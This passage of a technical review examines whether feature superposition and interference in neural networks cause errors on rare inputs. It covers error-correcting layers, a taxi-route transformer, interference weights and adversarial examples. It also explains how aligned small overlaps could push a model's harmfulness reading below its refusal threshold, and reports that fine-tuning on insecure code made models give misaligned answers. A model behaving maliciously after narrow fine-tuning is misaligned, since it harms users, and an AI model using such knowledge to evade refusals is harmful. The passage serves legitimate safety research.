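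Scores read directly from the activations would help, because a moving threshold does not affect them. A weaker signal brings the average harmful score closer to the average harmless one, more noise widens the spread of both groups, and a constant shift moves both averages by the same amount. Some of the spread would come from real differences between the prompts, so the rare and common prompts would need to match in content.

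### Why the number of active features matters

In the example, increasing the number of other active features from 100 to 400 would double the cross-talk, because random contributions add up with the square root of their number. Keeping the error rates constant would then take four times as many dimensions.

Guaranteeing accuracy for every possible combination takes many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs so that one fixed linear readout per feature stays within a given error, whichever k features are active. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows with k². If k features can all push a reading the same way, each overlap must be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving them takes four times as many dimensions.

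With 100 active features and a permitted error of 0.5, each overlap would have to be below 0.005. The typical overlap is that small only at about 40,000 dimensions, and getting the largest overlaps below 0.005 would require even more dimensions. In the 4,096-dimensional example, 100 overlaps of 1/64 with the same sign would add up to 1.56, which is larger than a signal of 1.

Arranging the features more cleverly does not avoid this. Garg and colleagues proved that if a layer has too few dimensions, some readout must have at least 2k features that overlap with it too strongly. At least k of those overlaps share a sign, and an input that activates those k features produces an error above the limit. For features that are either present or absent, adding an offset and a ReLU to the readout does not substantially change the bound.

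A more elaborate decoder, which searches for the sparsest combination of features that could have produced the activation vector, needs dimensions only in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. But it must solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer's readout cannot do.

Shi and colleagues point out that the k² result covers the worst combination, and that average accuracy on a particular distribution of inputs can be different. Some of the worst combinations are probably rare, because training does little to prevent errors on combinations that almost never occur. This is an inference, since the theorem shows only that bad combinations exist. A rare combination chosen at random need not be one of them.

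### Error correction between layers

A language model has dozens of layers, and each works with the output of the one before. If every layer added a little cross-talk and passed it on, the errors could grow exponentially with depth. To prevent this, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) describes a layer that reduces the errors in the features before the next calculation.

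Their layer is designed for features that are either absent (0) or present (1). Each feature connects to a random set of neurons, with weights of +1 or −1. Each neuron adds up the readings it receives and rounds the total to the nearest integer if that integer is within a third of it, so 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0. Between one third and two thirds, the output rises steeply, so 0.4 becomes 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.8. Later layers recover a feature by multiplying each of its neurons' outputs by the sign of the connection and averaging the results.

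Rounding removes errors completely only if they are small. Rounding the readings in the refusal example directly would fully correct about 97% of them when the standard deviation of cross-talk is 0.156, but only about 71% when it doubles. In the actual design, quadrupling the number of stored features halves the incoming error that the layer can tolerate. The layer can also lose information when three or more active features share a neuron, because it cannot output a total above 2 or below −2.

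Hänni and colleagues argue that a network with d dimensions can work with roughly d^1.5 features through many layers by alternating calculation with correction. Shi and colleagues describe this argument for deep networks as a proof sketch. It applies to very large networks in which few features are active at once. It allows errors on a negligible fraction of the permitted combinations of features, so it doesn't guarantee correct results on the particular combinations an attacker might choose.

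Hänni and colleagues show that such correction is possible, but not that training produces it. The evidence for such correction in language models comes from experiments that disturb their activations. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an activation vector in an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. The range of angles with little effect is called an activation plateau.

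A plateau alone could mean that the model ignores all small changes. Error correction should be more selective, preserving real features while suppressing cross-talk, which is a mixture of small overlaps. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared rotations towards a single concept, such as wealth or gender, with rotations towards a mixture of two. They computed each concept's direction from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", using the same method as for a harmfulness direction.

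An exponent, p, summarises the comparison. If only the overall size of the disturbance matters, p is 2, and a mixture leaves the plateau at the same size as a single concept. If the model is especially sensitive to the individual concepts, a mixture has to be larger to leave the plateau, and p is above 2. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 across 318 pairs of concept directions, compared with 2.03 for random directions. The exponent for concept directions also stayed above 2 in five other models, at other layers, and on Chinese text and computer code.

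The effect is modest. At p = 2.42, the paper's formula implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 6% further than a single concept, compared with 41% further under complete selectivity. The measurement probably understates the selectivity, because directions estimated from prompts only approximate the features the model uses. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along moderately misaligned ones.

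Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest that the plateaus might reflect a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference. Or ordinary activations might lie on a curved surface, with the network returning small deviations to it, in which case correction would not operate on separate feature directions. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature, because when they searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

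### Whether correction holds on unfamiliar inputs

None of these measurements involved rare inputs. The main experiment used 30 snippets of web text, each five tokens long. The concepts included refusal and honesty, but the ten languages, such as French and Arabic, were all widely used. The experiment also added artificial disturbances rather than measuring the interference features cause when active together.

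Correction may be weaker on unfamiliar inputs. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that networks with random weights have no such stable regions. The regions appear during training, and their boundaries sharpen as training continues or models get larger. If training creates this robustness, it presumably does so mainly for the activations that training data produce.

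*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) provides some indirect support. The experimenters built artificial activation vectors by adding up feature directions from a sparse autoencoder. These vectors lacked plateaus like those around real activations. This suggests that familiar features are not enough for correction and may also need to occur in a realistic arrangement. But artificial vectors can be unrealistic in ways that activations from real text never are, however unusual the text, so the result may not apply to a request in Yoruba.

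The design of Hänni and colleagues, however, corrects errors by rounding, which depends on the size of an error and not on which features caused it. Rounding should therefore work as well for a new combination of features as for a common one, if the total cross-talk is no larger. Correction should fail on unfamiliar inputs if training has tuned it to cancel particular, frequent patterns of interference, or if those inputs produce more cross-talk than rounding can remove. Existing measurements do not show which kind of correction language models use. Repeating the plateau experiment on rare and common prompts with similar meanings and similar numbers of active features would help to find out.

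Correction can also make a mistake permanent. If a weak signal and some cross-talk leave the harmfulness reading at 0.3, rounding changes it to 0. Later layers receive the same value as for a harmless request, so the uncertainty is lost. Researchers who look for interference only in the final layers could therefore find a reading that shows no interference but is still wrong.

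## Errors traced to interference in trained models

To find out whether interference causes mistakes despite error correction, researchers need a trained network in which they can identify the features and check every output. A transformer (the type of network used in language models) that plans taxi routes nearly meets these requirements.

### A taxi model that loses its place

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride is a string of tokens giving the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as N or SW. The model learns to predict the next turn without being given a map. In the version trained on random routes, 99% of the predicted turns followed real streets. But when the researchers drew the map implied by its routes, it was a tangle that looked little like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was far from having learned the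 street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same model, which they call TaxiGPT, and found an accurate map. They computed a direction for each intersection by subtracting average activation vectors, as is done for a harmfulness direction. In layer 18 of 48, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The model also uses these directions to choose turns. When the researchers replaced the direction for the taxi's current intersection with that of one next to the destination, the model chose the turn that would be right from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they swapped in random intersections.

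TaxiGPT stores 4,516 intersection directions in a 1,600-dimensional space, but 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about two-thirds.

The trouble appears in a stress test with long trips, where the destination is typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. In this test, 8.5% of rides include an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues define a "deep-and-far" regime, in which the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These states make up 0.1% of states in training-like rides and 5.4% in the stress test, but account for 57.4% of the test's illegal moves. An illegal move in the test is therefore about 24 times as likely in one of these states as in any other.

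Beckmann and colleagues measured signal strength as the activation vector's component along the true intersection's direction, and noise as the typical size of its components along a sample of 96 intersection directions. Noise grows as a ride gets longer. The signal is weaker when the destination is far away, when the route so far is unlikely, and when many other directions lie close to the true one. The signal usually strengthens during a ride, but it drops sharply in deep-and-far states.

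The weaker the signal, the less noise it takes to cause a mistake. Suppose the signal is 500. An intersection whose direction overlaps with the true one by 0.65 reads 325, so another 175 from noise would make it the strongest reading. An intersection with an overlap of only 0.08 reads 40 and would need another 460. If the signal falls to 171, the median in the worst group of failures, the second intersection needs only about 157, and the model can confuse its position with almost any other on the map.

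The researchers sorted the illegal moves by the activations just before each move. They then removed the noise, but not the true signal, from the dimensions that encode position and measured how much the probability of an illegal move fell.

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | State of the activations | Illegal-move probability removed with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A partly similar intersection has the strongest reading | 80% |
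| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection has the strongest reading, but others still promote illegal turns | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | An unrelated intersection has the strongest reading | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and noise is high | 74% |

Most of the remaining 6% occurred because the model picks each turn at random according to its probabilities, and occasionally picks one with a probability near zero.

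Strengthening the signal also worked, removing 56% of the illegal-move probability in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption. When the researchers added the correct intersection's vector after every move of a ride, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. They could also produce the failure by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the model had its position right. Together, these results are evidence that a weak signal relative to noise causes the failure.

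The experiment doesn't show how much of the cause is interference from other active features, because removing the noise removes both the cross-talk and the residual in the readout formula. A taxi is at only one intersection at a time, so no second intersection feature should be active. The noise is whatever other activity falls in the dimensions that encode position. It changes from visit to visit and is spread across the map, only slightly favouring nearby intersections. Full corruption, the largest group, is also a poor example of an error caused by overlap, because the mistaken intersection's feature hardly overlaps with the true one's.

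Training may have produced some of the weakening of the signal. When Beckmann and colleagues changed only the destination token, from a nearby place to a distant one, the signal weakened in 87% of cases. They suspect a learned adjustment but don't know what it is for.

The rare inputs here combine a long ride so far with a long way still to go. In one experiment, the researchers kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. This shows that distant destinations cause failures, but nobody varied how often such rides occurred in training, and long trips might be hard for the model even if they were common. Retraining it on more of these rides, which the paper suggests as an improvement, would help to show whether their rarity contributes to the failures.

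A smaller model also provides evidence against a simple shortage of room as the cause of the errors. It has 384 dimensions instead of 1,600, and its intersection directions are packed about as tightly, with an average angle of 47 degrees between nearest neighbours, but it made an illegal move on only 3.3% of stress rides. This may be because it had trained on about six times as many tokens, counting repeats. If so, more training can make crowded features much more reliable without giving them more space.

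### Why many mix-ups are harmless

TaxiGPT misreads its position at about 1.5% of steps in the stress test, but most of these misreadings do not lead to an illegal move because the model tends to store intersections with the same legal turns close together. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections by their legal turns into 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the model's direction for the intersection was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. They call this arrangement affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a situation allows.

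If two intersections at opposite ends of Manhattan both allow only north and east, the model still chooses a legal turn when it confuses them. When the model recovered from a misreading, the mistaken intersection typically overlapped with the true one by 0.65 and shared all its legal turns. When it did not recover, the typical overlap was 0.38 and only a third of the legal turns were shared.

The model can then correct itself, because it works out its position partly from the positions it recorded on previous moves. On rides of around 30 moves, erasing all of those records cut the accuracy of its current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing all but the last six cut it only to 91.7%. In the stress test, the model corrected about two-thirds of its misreadings within five moves.

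This benefit differs from the one in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, where overlap between correlated features improves the reading. In TaxiGPT, the reading is wrong but the error does little harm.

Something similar could protect refusals if a language model stored its representations of dangerous substances close to one another and away from those of harmless ones. But TaxiGPT groups intersections by legal turns because its training rewards those. A language model's main training stage rewards predicting the next token, so the model would presumably group concepts that lead to similar text, and these may call for very different safety decisions.

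### Predicting which combinations fail

Even without a full list of a language model's features, researchers can measure the overlap between chosen concepts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used such overlaps to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong. They estimated a direction for each concept from inputs that contain it separately, then computed an interference score for the combination:

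score = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here n is the number of directions, and the cosine is the overlap between two directions scaled to length one. With two concepts, the score is half their overlap. If three concepts have pairwise overlaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the totals for each concept are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

The score measures overlap, not interference itself, because it leaves out signal strength, the sign of the overlap, and any active features beyond the concepts in question.

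Garg and colleagues showed that overlapping features can still be perfectly readable if the network uses the right readouts. Lu and colleagues argue that real readouts are probably slightly off, and they prove that the damage from this error can grow with the length of the activation vector. Two features at strength 1 produce a vector of length 1.41 if their directions are at right angles, and nearly 2 if the directions almost coincide. The same error could therefore do up to 41% more damage with the longer vector, a fairly modest increase. By this argument, opposed directions should reduce the damage because they produce a shorter vector, but the score counts them as just as risky as aligned ones.

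The first test used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small networks on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. They kept the total number of training examples at 100,000, so lower coverage meant more repetitions of each command. At low coverage, the directions for a network's concepts clustered by role, with actions such as "jump" in one group and modifiers such as "twice" in another. At higher coverage, the directions spread out more evenly, and accuracy on held-out commands rose from 79% to 99.9% in networks with 64 dimensions and from 17% to 96% in networks with 8.

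Of the three studies, only this one varies rarity experimentally, and it varies the rarity of combinations. Training on fewer combinations changed both the geometry and the accuracy. The study does not establish that the change in geometry lowers accuracy, because Lu and colleagues compared scores only between commands within the same network. In every network that made enough mistakes to test, commands with higher scores failed more often. The relationship was weak for individual commands, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.28 at the two lowest levels of coverage. Lu and colleagues report that command length, co-occurrence and other statistics of the training data did not explain the relationship.

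The number of dimensions also seems to matter. At 4% coverage, increasing it from 8 to 12 raised accuracy from 17% to 70%. However, that change also enlarged other parts of the network, and going from 32 dimensions to 64 made no difference.

The researchers then tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on two-step questions, such as the birth year of *1984*'s author. They kept only questions where the model could answer each step separately, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to combine them. When they grouped the questions by interference score, groups with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855. Two larger models, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, gave similar results.

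A correlation across groups of questions can be much stronger than one across individual questions, because averaging removes most of the other reasons a question is easy or hard. For individual questions the correlation was −0.21, so the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer was right. Other causes could explain much of the rest. The score is still useful for choosing what to test, which is the paper's main purpose.

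The result also depends on how the researchers prepared the activations. Representations in Llama cluster by things like the type of prompt, which can hide the overlaps of interest, so the researchers first subtracted each cluster's average. Without this step, the correlation for individual questions became +0.18, meaning that higher scores went with *more* correct answers. The step is well justified, since the expected pattern appears within pairs of clusters even without it. But the result deserves some caution, because its sign depends on this step and the researchers identified the clusters by looking at plots of the data.

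For facts in other languages, the researchers treated each question as a combination of a fact and a language. They took the fact's direction from an English prompt, such as "the capital of Spain is", and represented the language by the directions along which activations varied most over 1,200 passages of text in that language. In all ten languages, Llama-3.2-3B was wrong more often about facts whose directions overlapped more with the language's directions.

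Lu and colleagues measured how well the score picked out failures using the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of real failures among the questions ranked as riskiest, and a random ranking would give the overall failure rate. The score reached 0.42 for Dutch, against a failure rate of 0.22, but for Korean it was barely better than chance, at 0.77 against 0.71. The results also held for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, except for Chinese on Qwen. The researchers suggest that Qwen, which was trained heavily on Chinese as well as English, may represent facts directly in Chinese instead of combining a shared fact with a language.

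Testing within each language was sensible because it stops the general difficulty of a language from producing the correlation. But it also means the results can't explain why models do worse in one language than another, such as in Yoruba than in English. They suggest only why a model might get one capital right in Japanese and another wrong. The ten languages also didn't include any low-resource ones.

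The evidence connecting the score to errors is all correlational. Concepts that lie close together may be similar in other ways that make them hard to combine, and nobody moved the directions apart in these language models to see whether the answers improved. The TaxiGPT study did run that experiment, but not on a language model.

### Connections that exist only because of overlap

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have studied the same problem in the network's weights. If features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the resulting unwanted connections "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

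In the 120-degree example, suppose a network only has to copy each of the three features to the next layer. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. But because the features share two dimensions, each connects to the others with an interference weight of −½. When Olah and colleagues trained a similar toy network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights agreed. In their main setup the interference weights differed, as one would expect if they are accidents of how the features happened to fit.

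Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer network trained on real text, with 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the network as a list of 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and predicted tokens. These connections are called virtual weights because the network doesn't store them separately and they all pass through the same 256 dimensions.

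In one example, the network processes the word ACETYLCHOLINE in pieces and correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to a predicted token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It would have no reason to exist if training could set each connection independently.

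The network still gets the word right because other connections outweigh this one. Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the network's output probabilities, averaged over the training text. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight is harmful, but it is around a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

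Most of the 331 million connections matter very little on ordinary text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1% less probability. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, and removing 99% made the network perform much worse.

Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight sampled was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The total harm from the harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from the helpful ones.

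Turner and colleagues removed weights and measured the effect, so their experiments give causal evidence that interference harms a trained language model's predictions. On typical text, the harm is small. They did not vary how rare the inputs were, and their measurements would largely miss harm confined to rare inputs. Effectiveness is an average over the training text, so the 70% of weights that can be removed with little harm may include some that do real damage on the few inputs they affect.

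In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. They suspected that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. An unusual input that activates both features would bring the weight between them into use.

How much interference weights matter for safety depends on whether the goal is robustness or alignment. Robustness is about whether a model keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. If so, interference weights are a concern for robustness. Alignment is about whether a model has the aims its developers intended. For alignment, Olah and colleagues think it likely that researchers can ignore interference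 weights, or at least that these matter much less than real ones. They describe interference weights as essentially noise that training does not favour, so a learned aim would presumably be found in the real weights.

They write that this view "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced of it, and they ask readers to treat the whole note like early results shared at a lab meeting. The finding that the most effective weights are mostly helpful fits their view for ordinary text. But a model that has learned to refuse and then fails to do so when a request comes in an odd format has a robustness problem, even if its aims are fine. So the view could be entirely right about alignment, and interference could still cause missed refusals on rare inputs.

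Nobody in the three lines of work measured refusal, honesty or any other safety behaviour. The errors measured were illegal turns, wrong commands and facts, and poorer predictions of the next token. Nobody checked whether the harmfulness direction is as crowded as the directions for Manhattan's intersections.

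## Attacks and fine-tuning that act through overlapping features

On ordinary text, interference seems to do little harm on average, but an attacker can search for the inputs where it does the most harm. Some researchers think adversarial examples work this way, including images that a classifier mislabels after changes too small for a person to see.

An adversarial example is an extreme kind of rare input. The features it activates may each be common, but natural data almost never contains them in that combination.

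### How small overlaps add up

Suppose an input activates n features at strength 1, and each has an overlap of size e with the direction the network reads. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the total interference is typically about √n × e. If the signs are all the same, the total is n × e, which is √n times larger. That is 10 times larger for 100 features and 100 times larger for 10,000.

Many changes that are each negligible can therefore matter together. In the earlier refusal example, the typical overlap was 1/64, a harmful request had a reading of 1, and the model refused above 0.5. Suppose 2,500 features each change by 0.02. If their effects are random, the harmfulness reading moves by about 0.016. If they all lower it, the reading falls from 1 to 0.22, and the model does not refuse.

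Errors may also build up from layer to layer. Gorton and Lewis point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the features an attack wrongly activates in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere with other features.

### Varying the amount of superposition

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) also tested its toy model with attacks that changed an input by at most a tenth of the average input size. The model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to draw conclusions about real networks, since adversarial examples have other good explanations that don't involve superposition.

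Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack on 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They varied how often the features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. This is consistent with the attack working by adding up overlaps, because a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other.

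Changing the sparsity changed the inputs as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should have made the sparser networks look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active to pass on a disturbance.

Stevinson and colleagues varied superposition more directly. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. Adding classes without adding dimensions forces the class directions to overlap more. The table gives the share of inputs the network classified correctly under attack.

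| Size of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that alone doesn't explain the results. The network with ten classes in five dimensions did much better than the one with six classes in two dimensions (87.2% against 31.0%). Independent researchers who repeated the experiment found the same decline, although several of their figures differed.

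When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the directions were at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed a network's answer without also changing the correct answer. The table shows less than 100% for these networks because it also counts other mistakes. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

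They also used the overlaps to calculate which small change to an input should be most damaging. A search procedure found attacks that closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random changes. Together with the tests that removed the overlap, this is strong evidence that interference causes the vulnerability in these networks.

An attack on one network often works on another that was trained separately. In the toy networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the input features were independent and 98% of the time when strong correlations between them forced every network into a similar arrangement. So overlaps that come from patterns in the data can recur across networks, unlike the accidental interference weights in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues. Gong, Lai and colleagues report a similar result for language models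 in *Signal in the Noise*. Some pairs of features overlap strongly despite having unrelated meanings, and these overlaps recur across models and influence their output.

### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When an attack made one classifier mistake a truck for a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between class directions. Across attacks on ten-class networks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

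This correlation concerns the side effects of an attack and doesn't show whether the overlaps make the attack possible. If they did, widening the layer should have made the classifiers harder to attack, since the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. But Shi and colleagues note that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat. The attacks presumably exploited other weaknesses, which could include overlaps in earlier layers that nobody measured.

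Some networks compress their representations even without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a classifier with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The mechanism therefore seems to matter most when a network uses few dimensions. They conclude that superposition "*suffices* for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is *necessary*", and that it may be secondary where networks have more room.

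Gorton and Lewis found another sign of interference in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders to count the active features in its last stage. Ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images altered by a strong attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, a weaker attack barely changed the count, and an autoencoder may need more features to describe any activation vector unlike those it was trained on.

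### Whether training against attacks reduces superposition

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce superposition. This robust training adds attacked inputs, with the correct answers, to the training data. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, it reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, it halved the average interference between features. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

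In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi proposes that robust training reduces superposition by making a network abandon features that attacks can easily disrupt. In one test, a toy network had to store 30 strong features and 70 weak ones in 20 dimensions. Robust training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

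The weak features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones. At the highest sparsity, the permitted attack was about five times as large as an active weak feature, so robust training would favour ignoring the weak features even if they didn't overlap with anything. Still, if robust training has a similar effect in language models, it might remove faint signals that are needed for safety decisions on unusual inputs.

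Larger networks are harder to study because researchers do not know their features. In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on robustly trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but Shi and colleagues object that possible confounds are untested. For example, robust training might make activations simpler and therefore easier to reconstruct, without reducing the overlap between features.

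In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When the features had realistically unequal frequencies, every kind accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, the best recovered 43%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Good reconstruction of the activations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, especially the rare ones.

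Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and found that robust training can increase superposition. They calculated an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation in an autoencoder. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. With robust training, F as much as doubled in networks that distinguished two classes of image, but fell by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. In ResNet-18, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those short of capacity do so by removing them.

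This contradicts the simple prediction that more robust networks always have less superposition. It does not rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability, since F counts features and ignores the angles between them. F also gives little weight to rare features. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is only 1.2. So neither autoencoder measure helps much in determining whether robust training gives rare features more room.

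### Fine-tuning that spreads to harmful behaviour

Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, is more closely linked to safety behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to general questions, although the training data contains no such answers.

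Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that this happens because the features for insecure code overlap with features for harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning strengthens the insecure-code feature by moving activations along its direction. If that movement has size α, then

change in the harmful feature ≈ α(v_harmful · v_insecure)

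If the overlap is 0.2, raising the insecure-code feature by 1 also raises the harmful feature by 0.2. The paper's term for this is gradient spillover. As in the cat-and-happy example, a model could avoid the effect by reading the harmful feature along a different direction.

To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features whose activity best distinguished insecure from secure code, and another 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They measured the cosine similarity between features in the two groups and averaged the maximum similarities. They repeated this for secure code. They then fine-tuned five models on each kind of code, asked them eight questions such as "What is your wish?", and had another language model identify the misaligned answers. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

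| Model | Closeness to toxic features: secure code | Closeness to toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

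In every model, insecure code was closer to the toxic features and produced more misaligned answers. Incorrect advice on health, careers and law showed the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B compared with correct advice.

Closeness is a poor guide to the amount of misalignment, however. Llama had the highest closeness but fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. In Gemma-2 2B, secure code was less than a quarter as close as insecure code but still produced 56 misaligned answers, more than half as many as insecure code. Closeness and misalignment both fell as the Gemma models got larger, but that is only three models. With incorrect health advice, the 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model (546 against 297).

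It is also unclear whether the features are close because the model has too few dimensions to separate them. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code and toxic language often occur together in online forums, which could cause training to place their features close together. The features might also share a real component, such as carelessness about harm. Fine-tuning could strengthen that component directly, even in a model with unlimited dimensions. This would be generalisation from one kind of bad behaviour to another, so calling it interference would be misleading.

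The filtering experiment gives the theory some practical support. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the samples closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a reduction of 34.5%. Removing half the samples at random left 84 misaligned answers, so the smaller dataset was not the main reason. Having a language model choose which samples to remove worked almost as well as filtering by features, leaving 59.

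The geometric filter does not seem to have worked simply by removing most of the insecure code. If it had, the model should have become worse at predicting insecure code than it did after random removal. Its perplexity on insecure code, a measure of prediction error, was 1.760 after geometric filtering and 1.766 after random removal, compared with 1.820 when the language model chose the samples. The geometric filter therefore seems to have selected for something more specific. But it changed the training data, not the feature directions, so the result does not establish that overlap between features caused the misalignment. Minegishi and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational" and say the next step is to change the distance between features and see whether misalignment changes too.

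Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the misalignment varies across questions. They could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from its activations on the test questions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also moved the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions, especially when the two sets of activations had already occupied overlapping parts of the space. This is consistent with spillover, but the overlap is between whole activation patterns, which may be similar because the prompts share features.

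### Inputs that are rare by chance

An attacker can search for a combination of features that all interfere in the same direction, but nobody has selected the features in an ordinary user's unusual request this way. If 100 overlaps of equal size are each positive or negative at random, the chance that all of them lower the harmfulness reading is about one in 10³⁰. For an ordinary rare combination, the total interference from n overlaps of size e should usually be closer to √n × e than to n × e. The total could be larger if something about the input gives many overlaps the same sign, as a feature for an unfamiliar language might.

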